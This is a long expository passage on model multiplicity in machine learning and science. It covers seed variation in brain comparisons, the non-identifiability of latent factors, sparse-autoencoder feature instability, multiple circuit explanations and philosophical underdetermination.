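Chen and Bonner also tested whether the dimensions that networks share with each other are also shared with brains. They measured how well brain activity, recorded in scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs, predicted each dimension. Among the 20 retrained networks, dimensions that were more predictable from other networks tended to be more predictable from brains, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The correlation was 0.65 for 19 networks with different architectures and 0.68 for nine trained on different tasks. High-variance dimensions are easier to find in any system, and controlling for each dimension's variance rank reduced the three correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40.

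Very few dimensions appeared in the brain and in only some of the networks. When Chen and Bonner reduced a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions, its representational similarity to the brain barely changed. This would explain why very different networks have similar brain scores, because the scores depend mainly on a few dimensions that nearly all of them learn. The scores therefore contain little information about the rest of a network. Brain scans combine the activity of many neurons, so dimensions missing from the scans could still exist in the brain.

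Networks can share a dimension that doesn't closely resemble brain activity. Untrained networks also had dimensions in common, because their random filters respond to the same statistics of natural images, but these dimensions resembled brain activity much less than those shared by trained networks.

Later work supports the link between shared and brain-like dimensions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques (r = 0.74) and human similarity judgements (r = 0.76). These are correlations across models, so some other property, such as better training data, could contribute to both the sharing and the better predictions.

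### Using several networks in a brain comparison

Training several networks per architecture, each with a different seed, shows how much of a difference in brain scores could be due to the seed. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.015, and one architecture is truly better than another by 0.02. With one network of each, the worse architecture would score higher about 17% of the time. With ten of each, it would have the higher average score about 0.1% of the time.

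The variation between seeds can be much smaller than that. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained networks with several learning rules, using five seeds per rule, and compared them with human brain scans using RSA. In the early visual areas V1 and V2, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.006. Untrained networks scored 0.031 higher in V1 than networks trained by backpropagation, so that difference is unlikely to come from the seeds. In IT, most of the ranges overlapped, but the choice of images added more uncertainty than the seeds did. The 95% interval for the difference between untrained and trained networks ran from −0.014 to 0.004, and narrowing it would require more images, since adding networks would hardly help.

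Mehrer and colleagues found large differences in representation between seeds, but brain scores differ only slightly. Both results can hold if the scores depend mainly on dimensions that every seed produces. Testing several networks is therefore most useful for claims about the rest of the representation, such as how a layer arranges individual images or what a particular unit responds to. A feature that appears in all ten copies of a network could still come from the architecture or the training images, so researchers have to vary those too.

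## When can a learned latent variable count as a discovery?

A latent variable is an unmeasured quantity that a model infers from data. Psychologists infer general ability from test scores this way, and neural networks can infer latent variables with much less guidance. An autoencoder, for example, passes each input through a layer with only a few units and then tries to reconstruct the input, so those units have to carry most of the information. Suppose two units are enough to reconstruct videos of a swinging pendulum. It would be premature to conclude that the network has discovered the two quantities that govern the motion if another network could reconstruct the videos just as well from two different quantities.

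### Rotated factors

Suppose two hidden factors, z1 and z2, are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and produce two measurements:

x1 = 2·z1 and x2 = z1 + z2

Now rotate the axes by 45° to get two new factors, u1 = (z1 − z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 + z2)/√2. These are also independent and standard normal, and the same measurements are

x1 = √2·u1 + √2·u2 and x2 = √2·u2

Under both descriptions, x1 has variance 4, x2 has variance 2 and their covariance is 2. Means, variances and covariances determine a normal distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions. But if x1 and x2 are the activity of two genes, the descriptions differ scientifically: the first includes a factor, z2, that affects only the second gene, and the other includes a factor, u1, that affects only the first. Any other rotation of the factors would fit equally well.

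### Why nonlinear models make it worse

Because a neural network can turn factors into data in almost any way, the same problem arises for factors that aren't normally distributed. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we convert each to the normal score with the same percentile, rotate the two scores by 45°, and convert back, the results are again independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each depends on both original factors. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.5) has normal scores of 1.28 and 0. Rotation makes both scores 0.91, which converts back to 0.82. If z1 alone falls from 0.9 to 0.5, both new factors fall from 0.82 to 0.5. A network that undoes these steps before producing the data will generate exactly the same data from the new factors.

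Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources can't in general be recovered after nonlinear mixing. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version for "disentangled" representations, in which each learned variable is supposed to match one real factor. For any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution even though each of their factors depends on every original one, so a method that uses only the data can't identify the real set.

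The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, so it doesn't rule out success on a particular kind of data. A method may happen to be biased toward the right factors, for instance because its network can represent them more easily. But that bias has to come from the method and suit the data.

### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods had suitable preferences by training six kinds of variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that also pushes its latent variables towards a simple distribution. They used seven sets of images with known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each, and scored the results on six measures of disentanglement.

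On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed explained the remaining 41%. The seed therefore mattered about as much as the method, and a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. The range of penalties was deliberately wide, and a narrower range would probably have increased the seed's share.

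Good runs are difficult to recognise because calculating any of the disentanglement scores requires knowing the true factors, at least for many of the images. Quantities that don't require this knowledge, such as reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with the scores, as expected from the theorem, since right and wrong factors can reconstruct the data equally well.

The team also tested whether settings chosen on one dataset worked on another. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score also changed. Even with a good setting, researchers still wouldn't know which of its 50 runs to trust.

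These percentages come from simple images and 2018 methods, so they may not apply to newer systems. The selection problem is more general, because a scientist looking for unknown factors has no labels to check them against.

### State variables from video

Physics offers a good test because the right variables are often known. A system's state variables are a smallest set of quantities that determines how it will move next. A double pendulum, one arm hanging from the end of another, has four: the angle and angular velocity of each arm. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find such variables from video alone. They first trained a network to predict the next frames, then used the distances between neighbouring points in its internal activity to estimate how many independent quantities that activity contained. A second network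 compressed the activity into that number of variables.

For the double pendulum, the estimated number of variables was 4.7. Columbia Engineering (2022), where the team worked, reported that two of the four variables corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The team could not match the other two to velocities, energies or any combination they tried, although the network predicted the motion well. Kramer (2022), in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, points out that such variables have no units and that an expert still has to interpret them.

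Columbia Engineering also reported that the program found the same number of variables each time it restarted, but the variables were different. The announcement gives no figures for the repeated runs, so it doesn't show how closely the estimates from those runs agreed.

The second half of the claim is easy to believe, because even a simple pendulum has many equally good pairs of variables. For small swings, and with time in suitable units, the angle θ and angular velocity ω follow

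dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ

Let a = θ − ω and b = θ + ω. Then

da/dt = b and db/dt = −a

The new variable a is √2 times the angle one-eighth of a cycle earlier. The equations for both pairs of variables have exactly the same form, so choosing the variables with the simplest law would not single out one pair. But every such pair describes the motion with two variables, so the number of variables can be identifiable even when the variables themselves are not, provided that the video shows everything that affects the motion.

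In practice, the number has also depended on the method. Zhang and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, repeated the original procedure on three random splits of the data and compared it with their own method, TIDE, which favours variables that change smoothly over time.

| System | True number | Reported in 2022 | Original method, repeated in 2024 | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
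| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | not given | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Inflatable "air dancer" | unknown | 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Flames | unknown | 24 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

For the elastic pendulum, the repeated estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.04 but were about 1.5 too low, which shows that repeated runs of one procedure can give consistent but wrong estimates. For the flames, nobody knows the true number, and the three estimates range from 8 to 24.

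Smoothness made the variables easier to interpret. The original method's variables jumped abruptly between frames, while TIDE's changed gradually. When Zhang and Lipson searched for formulas expressing the single pendulum's variables in terms of its angle and angular velocity, the mean squared error was 0.006 for TIDE and 0.34 for the original method. But smoothness only narrows the choice of variables. In the example, a and b are just as smooth as θ and ω, and TIDE's first variable for the single pendulum was still a complicated combination of sines of the angle.

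### What can fix the axes

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), an equivalence class is a set of explanations that can't be told apart using the available evidence. A researcher can claim whatever all explanations in the class share. To claim more, the researcher needs an assumption or a new kind of data that makes the class smaller.

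Independent component analysis relies on one such set of assumptions: the factors are independent, at most one is normally distributed, and the data are a linear mixture of them. Suppose z1 and z2 are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that they fill a square. The 45° rotation turns the square into a diamond. When u2 has its highest value, u1 must be 0, so u1 and u2 aren't independent and the method can reject them as the factors. If nonlinear mixtures were allowed, the percentile trick would restore independence and the method could no longer do this.

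For nonlinear mixtures, a recorded auxiliary variable, such as the time or the experimental condition, can replace the assumption of linearity. Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2020. The two normal factors illustrate the idea. Suppose both have variance 1 in one condition, but the variance of z1 rises to 4 in another. The covariance of u1 and u2 in the second condition is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so only the original axes are independent in both conditions. If both variances had risen to 4, u1 and u2 would still have been independent, and the second condition would not have helped identify the original axes. The theorem therefore requires enough conditions in which the factors change in sufficiently different ways. It also assumes that the factors are independent within each condition, that their distributions belong to a certain family, and that the mixing process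 is the same in every condition.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. If an experimenter changes z1 and leaves z2 alone, only one variable changes in the original description, but both change in the rotated one. The experimenter doesn't always need to know which factor changed. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which are trained on pairs of examples that differ in a few unknown concepts. They learn variables of which only a few change within each pair. The method's guarantee depends on which changes occur. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. In the two-factor example, if every pair changed z1 and z2 by the same amount, only u2 would change, and the method would favour the rotated axes.

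Sparsity can also help without pairs, if few factors are active at a time. If at least one of z1 and z2 is zero in each case, a plot of x1 against x2 shows two straight lines, one for each factor. With thousands of factors that overlap and are only roughly sparse, the lines are much harder to find.

Even when these assumptions hold, the data don't fully determine the factors. Their order is arbitrary, and the model fits equally well if a factor is doubled and its effect on the data halved, or if the signs of both are reversed. Results for nonlinear models often allow any one-to-one change to a factor's scale, so z and z³ count as the same variable. Once the factor's direction is fixed, researchers can then say which cases have more of it, but not that one case has twice as much as another. They also need information from outside the model to name the factor.

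### Agreement between restarts

Researchers can't always test these assumptions, so they may restart the algorithm several times and trust the factors that recur. This can fail because every run may share the same arbitrary bias. Bensmail cites Ma and colleagues (2026), who studied matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of data as the product of two smaller tables. They found that a factorisation could reconstruct the data accurately and recur across restarts without recovering the factors that generated the data.

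Principal component analysis, one of the simplest forms of matrix factorisation, shows how this happens. It finds the direction with the most variance, then the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the first. With unlimited data on x1 and x2 from the first example, the leading component is always 0.85·x1 + 0.53·x2. This equals 2.23·z1 + 0.53·z2, so it mixes both original factors, and it also mixes u1 and u2. The two components together reconstruct the data perfectly. Every restart gives the same components, but only because the method has a rule for choosing axes.

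### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers also search for hidden factors inside neural networks. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful features in the model's activity. A sparse autoencoder represents each pattern of activity as a combination of a few directions from a learned list of thousands. Researchers have also applied the method to biological models, where a feature might suggest a property of proteins or DNA that nobody has described.

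Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features an autoencoder learns depend on the random seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the activity of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and paired their features one to one. Each feature has one set of weights that detects it and another that adds it to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both sets of weights matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity that high.

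Training runs that each learned about 32,000 features from Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of them. Runs that learned 131,000 features from the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. In nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words. So a clear description of a feature does not show that a second run would find it.

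Overlap also fell when the autoencoder had more features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the active features were more consistent than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest. Earlier studies of small autoencoders that use the penalty had found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to a loss surface with many separate low points. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

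### Replies to the seed result

One reply is that the runs have more in common than a count of matching features suggests. Lan and colleagues (2024) found that feature spaces are similar even across different language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared many seeds, models and types of autoencoder. Stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or format, but as a group they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds.

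This resembles the rotation problem. If two runs find the same plane but different axes within it, only the plane is reproducible. A researcher could then claim that the model represents something in that plane, but not that it contains the particular feature found in one run. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable autoencoders by pooling features from several seeds. Pooling makes the features depend less on any one run, but the axes could still reflect biases that all the runs share.

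Another possibility is that the autoencoders need more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one design, applied to the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens, so it gives little indication of whether the features would recur.

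The experiment doesn't show how far agreement between seeds would rise. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the feature has the same position in both autoencoders' lists of many thousands of features. This would be very unlikely unless the autoencoders had started from the same weights, which would itself make them more alike. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge as data accumulate, but they assume that all the best solutions contain the same features, which the seed experiments give reason to doubt.

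### Many mechanisms for one network

To explain a network, researchers look for circuits as well as features. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular task, and researchers try to state the algorithm it follows. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one such explanation passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough to check almost every candidate.

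The paper's main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

The team first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed. They found 85, each of which could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To count as a match, replacing a unit's activity had to change the output just as the algorithm predicted. 159 matches passed this test perfectly, including matches for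 both algorithms.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs (plus some noise in this experiment), so a candidate explanation has to account for very few cases. A circuit in a language model has to account for many more, which could eliminate most of the alternatives. Nobody can list all the candidates in a model of that size, so we don't know how many would remain. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if the aim is to predict or control a network, since any explanation that does this reliably is good enough.

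Multiplicity matters more when someone claims to have found the algorithm that a network uses. Researchers can test this claim more strictly than a claim about the hidden factors behind a dataset, because they can measure and intervene on every unit in the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving out any part. A circuit that computes XOR in isolation could fail this test if the rest of the network also affects the output.

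## Is model multiplicity a case of theory underdetermined by data?

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it can't settle whether to believe that theory or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, low loss in the two-predictor example restricts the sum of the two weights but hardly restricts how that sum is divided between them.

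Model multiplicity is a case of underdetermination in this broad sense. Philosophers usually use the term for a stronger thesis about scientific theories, which has several versions with different implications for fitted models.

### Failed predictions

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other theories. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The encyclopedia calls this holist underdetermination.

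Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that it travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this result counted against all the assumptions behind the particle theorists' prediction taken together, so the theorists could have kept the claim that light consists of particles and changed another assumption.

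Astronomers have made such choices with mixed success. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory and proposed an eighth planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they again kept the theory and looked for a planet they called Vulcan. It didn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's claim from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs.

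Analysts face this problem when a model fails on new data. If a gene signature fails at a second hospital, the genes may be irrelevant, or the hospital may use different equipment or record relapses differently. But this can happen even with only one candidate model, so it is a separate problem from multiplicity.

### Rival theories

Multiplicity is closer to contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports two or more rival theories. Philosophers often illustrate it with curves. Suppose that measurements at x = 0, 1 and 2 give y = 0, 1 and 2. The line y = x fits them, but so does

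y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number c. At x = 3 this formula gives 3 + 6c, so some value of c yields any prediction one likes. A fourth measurement, at x = 3, would fix c, but adding a further term, k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), to the fitted curve gives a new family of curves that fits all four points, whatever the number k.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, applies the idea of underdetermination to neural networks. Some kinds of network can approximate practically any function if they are large enough. An analyst can therefore add any desired prediction to the data, and some setting of the weights will fit both the original data and the added prediction. Scorzato concludes that a network's predictions depend on its architecture as well as on the data, and possibly on details of training.

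Underdetermination can be temporary or permanent. The particle and wave theories of light both explained refraction, and the tie lasted for generations. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, credits the white spot experiment with breaking it. In that experiment, physicists saw a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow, as the wave theory predicts. By contrast, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Bas van Fraassen used this example in 1980 to show that two theories can be empirically equivalent, so that no possible observation would favour either.

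### Laudan and Leplin's objections

In 1991 the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that empirical equivalence is less of a threat than it seems. One of their objections is that two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later. Scientists invent instruments that make new things observable, and they change the background assumptions they use to derive predictions.

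They also argued that evidence can favour one of two theories even if both have exactly the same observable consequences. For instance, one theory may follow from a more general theory that has independent support. Suppose genes A and B are always active together in the sampled patients, so models using either gene predict relapse equally well. If laboratory experiments show that switching off A slows cell division and switching off B does nothing, there is more reason to believe that A affects relapse. The experimental results are evidence about which explanation is right, even though neither fitted model predicts them.

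Defenders of underdetermination reply that a theory needs only some equivalent rival at any given time, not always the same one. They also apply equivalence to whole systems of belief, including background assumptions. Many philosophers are unconvinced until they see an actual rival. The convincing examples come from highly mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher responds to the general worry by asking for a specific alternative and then considering whether it is serious.

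This demand is easy to meet with fitted models. TreeFARMS listed about 265,000 good trees for the COMPAS data. But some rivals are trivial. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that van Fraassen's moving universes only add a claim to Newton's theory, and the theory itself implies that there can be no evidence for or against that claim. The sensible response is to drop it. Similarly, when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units, an analyst can avoid making any claim about the order. This doesn't work for x1 and x2 if the analyst fitted the models to find out which of them matters.

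### Unconceived alternatives

Stanford thinks underdetermination is a serious problem even without exact equivalence. It is enough that, whenever scientists decide whether to believe a theory, there is probably a very different one that the available evidence supports about as well. He accepts that today's best theories usually have better support than any proposed rival, but he is concerned about the rivals nobody has thought of.

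Stanford's evidence is historical. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to present-day physics. At each stage, he argues, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. Since this has happened in nearly every field, he infers that today's evidence probably also strongly supports theories nobody has conceived. He accepts that this induction is fallible. One could reply that scientists today are more numerous and search more widely than their predecessors, so they may miss fewer alternatives.

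A complete list of good models doesn't remove this worry, because it covers only the class of models the analyst chose and the variables somebody measured. In the FICO credit data, the outside risk estimate seemed essential only when researchers limited themselves to sparse trees. In that case researchers had already tried other kinds of model, but Stanford's argument suggests there will often be kinds that nobody has tried.

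### Fitted functions are not yet theories

In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021), who led the 2020 study of underspecification, compares the Rashomon effect to a problem in causal inference, where many causal models can be compatible with the same observed data, just as many functions can predict equally well. He calls the analogy inexact, and the comparison with scientific theories is inexact too.

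One reason is that the models in a Rashomon set don't contradict one another. In the two-predictor example, ŷ = x1 and ŷ = x2 both have an expected squared error of 1.025, and these two facts are compatible. The models conflict only when somebody adds an interpretation, such as "x1 influences the outcome and x2 does not". Apicella and colleagues use the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that put a case in the same class but associate that prediction with different features, and they add that this does not entail a causal claim about the models' internal workings.

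Another difference is that philosophers usually discuss rival theories that fit all the evidence equally well, whereas a Rashomon set allows a tolerance, so it can include models that the data show to be worse than the best one.

Theories also have to fit many kinds of evidence. Newton's gravitational constant must have the same value for falling stones, tides and planets. Scorzato points out that deep networks have no such constraint, because engineers retrain the weights for each new application and don't require them to stay close to their old values. A network fitted to one dataset therefore has many more rivals than an established theory. But scientists can often rule out some of these rivals with evidence that wasn't used to fit the model.

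The table shows what it would take to decide between several pairs of rivals.

| Rivals | Would more data of the same kind decide? | What else could? |
|---|---|---|
| ŷ = x1, or the equation with both predictors (correlation 0.95) | Yes, about 650 cases | Data in which the predictors are less correlated |
| Gene A or gene B, always active together | No | Switching one of them off |
| X affects Y and Y affects Z, or Y affects both | No | Changing X in an experiment |
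| Two networks that compute (a + b)² in different ways | No, if the data are inputs and outputs | Recording the hidden units |
| Newton's universe at rest, or in uniform motion | No | Nothing, if Newton's theory is true |

The first case is temporary underdetermination, which corresponds to Parikh's statistical multiplicity. In the next three, more data of the same kind would never break the tie, but other evidence could, so Laudan and Leplin's point about new instruments applies. Only Newton's universe is a case of the strongest philosophical thesis. More data or a different experiment could reduce most of the multiplicity that researchers have found in medicine, genomics and deep learning, although the experiment may be expensive, unethical or beyond current technology.

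### The same predictions from different mechanisms

*Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* argues that two theories with all the same observable consequences must also agree on many theoretical claims. It defends structural realism, the view that we can learn from science about the structure of the world rather than the nature of the things in it. According to this view, empirically equivalent theories do not really differ.

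This answer doesn't suit neural networks. The two networks that compute (a + b)² give the same output for every input, but they have a real difference that researchers can measure by looking inside them. Researchers have much less access to the inside of a brain, or to the process that produced a medical dataset, so they more often have to rely on agreement between predictions.

D'Amour argues that the range of possible mechanisms widened as predictions improved in the decade before 2021, even though a model that copies nature's outputs more closely might be expected to copy its inner workings too. Engineers gained accuracy in vision and language by searching more and more complex classes of models, and the trained networks often relied on shortcuts, such as an object's texture or patterns invisible to people. Later evidence that more capable models increasingly agree about which inputs are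 similar qualifies this conclusion, but the networks could still differ greatly in other respects.

### Is simplicity evidence?

If the evidence leaves several candidates, an analyst might average them, as Breiman suggested. D'Amour accepts that averaging makes predictions more stable and often more accurate, but objects that it rarely gives the right answer when the candidates are contradictory causal explanations. For example, if one explanation implies that raising X by one unit would raise Z by 0.5 and the other implies that it would have no effect on Z, the average of 0.25 is wrong whichever explanation is true.

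Scientists often choose between theories by their theoretical virtues, such as simplicity, scope and agreement with other theories. Some philosophers think theories with these virtues are more likely to be true, and others think they are only more convenient. Quine called the virtues pragmatic, but he also considered it rational to rely on them, because he thought responding to evidence consists in revising beliefs in accordance with these virtues.

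Tulodziecki rejects both of the usual positions. She argues that even if the virtues did indicate truth, they would settle few real disputes, because serious rivals generally all have them. In her view, a virtue has an epistemic role (one that concerns knowledge) when it helps a theory achieve a scientific aim in a particular dispute, and only historical research can show when that happens. This explains why no general rule has settled such disputes. It also means that an analyst can't cite simplicity as evidence in a particular case without explaining what it contributes there.

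Simplicity is also hard to define. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, explains that anyone can define a symbol Ξ so that a theory becomes the single equation Ξ = 0. The two-predictor example has a milder version of the problem. Let s = (x1 + x2)/2 and d = (x1 − x2)/2. The true equation, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, is then s, while the model ŷ = x1 becomes s + d. Which of the two uses fewer variables depends on whether the analyst describes the data with x1 and x2 or with s and d.

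Scorzato's solution is to compare theories only in formulations whose basic quantities scientists can measure directly, with an ordinary margin of error. This is meant to exclude Ξ, since nobody can measure an entire theory in that way. It wouldn't obviously help with x1 and x2, because their average is as easy to measure as either of them.

### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory seems to offer a better argument for simplicity. Suppose an analyst chooses from m models the one with the fewest errors on n training cases, drawn independently from the same source. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its true error rate exceeds that of the best of the m models by at most

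2·√( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 cases and δ = 5%, this is about 4 percentage points for a class of 100 models and 6 points for a class of a million. Similar results hold for infinite classes if their capacity, a measure of how many different patterns they can fit, is limited.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, stresses that simplicity here is a precondition for a guarantee about accuracy rather than a separate virtue. The formula depends only on the number of models in the class, so 100 very complicated models get the same guarantee as 100 simple ones. The guarantee is also relative to the best model in the class, which may itself be poor. It gives an analyst a reason to start with a small class, but no reason to think that the simplest of several equally accurate models is true. Sterkenburg adds that modern deep networks often predict well even though their classes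 are highly complex, which the classical theory doesn't explain.

Simplicity may still make a model's reliability easier to judge. Scorzato argues that people can't assess a model's assumptions if there are too many to review, and that it is easier to see what has to change when a simple model fails. These are good reasons to prefer a simple model, but they aren't evidence that its variables influence the outcome.

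### An algorithm's built-in preferences

A learning algorithm always selects one of the equally accurate models, even if the analyst has no preference. In the earlier linear system, the weights (3 − t, 2 − t, t) fit both training cases for any t. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights if it starts from zero. That gives t = 1.67 and a prediction of 1.67 for the unfamiliar case (1, 1, 0).

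Now suppose someone records the third feature in units a tenth the size, so that its values are ten times as large. The same algorithm reaches a solution equivalent to t = 2.49, and the prediction falls to 0.02. The facts haven't changed, but the algorithm's tendency toward small weights has a different effect in the new units.

Such preferences are called inductive biases. The "no free lunch" theorems show that every learning algorithm performs badly on some possible sources of data, so no bias is right for all of them. A bias can still reflect knowledge of the subject. Sterkenburg's example is a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and colleagues designed to apply the same small filters across the whole image. They reasoned that a filter that detects a useful shape in one place will probably be useful in others. Evidence about images can support that assumption.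 The preference for small weights in the linear system has no such support unless the analyst has reason to expect small weights in those units.

### Against theory-free science

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning cannot draw conclusions from data without theory, because any inference from observed cases to new ones needs assumptions. Some scientists and journalists have suggested that it can, but Andrews argues that trying to do without theory leads to bad science.

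One of the two cases Andrews compares is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and used biological knowledge at every stage. Its inputs included related proteins from other species, because parts of a protein that change together as the protein evolves may touch each other. Its designers also penalised predictions that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds.

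The other case comes from the study of gene activity in single cells, where researchers commonly compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional picture and look for groups of cells. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the method in 2021 on data with a known shape. The picture obscured the shape and showed groups that weren't there. The method depends on assumptions about which distances to preserve, although researchers had favoured it partly because it seemed free of human assumptions.

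Two chosen cases can't show how often ignoring theory causes failure, but Andrews's argument that some assumptions are unavoidable doesn't depend on those cases. The linear system supports the argument, since even the choice of units affected the result. D'Amour reaches a similar practical conclusion and recommends stating more precisely what a model has to do or estimate, building in well-founded constraints and designing better data collection.

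### Do values fill the gap?

If data alone can't determine a conclusion, social and political values may influence which conclusion is drawn. Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) argues that this makes learning algorithms value-laden even in principle. In Sterkenburg's account of her argument, algorithms need rules for going beyond the data, such as a preference for simplicity. Choosing those rules requires a justification, which is likely to depend on the program's social purpose and context.

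Johnson also argues that a rule that looks purely scientific can contain social values. Regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolisms, and women then took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as standard was a kind of simplicity, but Johnson argues that it had male privilege built into it. She also argues that the acceptable error rate is partly an ethical matter, because it depends on how much harm the errors would do. An image-recognition program that switches on an office light can be allowed more mistakes than one that stops a car from hitting people.

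Ravit Dotan (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems. Without assumptions about the problem, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis over another. Other scientific virtues would then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and she proposes non-epistemic values, such as social or political ones, as natural candidates to provide it.

Sterkenburg replies that an assumption can be a belief about the subject. A chemist who thinks that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the form of all samples of a salt from a few. The chemist makes this assumption because it seems true. If the problem of induction means that no such assumption has an ultimate justification, social values can't supply one either. He also objects that Dotan's strongest claim, that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, depends on treating every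 possible learning problem as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that there is nothing to learn. But he accepts that her argument needs only the weaker point that some assumptions are necessary.

Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that algorithms are value-free. The designers of the digit-reading network chose some of its details for convenience, and the evidence didn't determine their choice of loss function. He also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the design of an algorithm from decisions about what it is for. He leaves aside the argument from the consequences of errors, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest. He and Johnson disagree mainly over whether scientific reasons reduce to social ones, and his examples make a good case that they don't.

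The distinction between using a model and believing its explanation matters more when several models are equally accurate. Rudin and colleagues see multiplicity as an opportunity to choose a simpler or fairer model without losing performance. Values are a proper basis for that choice, but they give no reason to believe that the chosen model's variables are the ones that influence the outcome.

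## What can be claimed from one fitted model?

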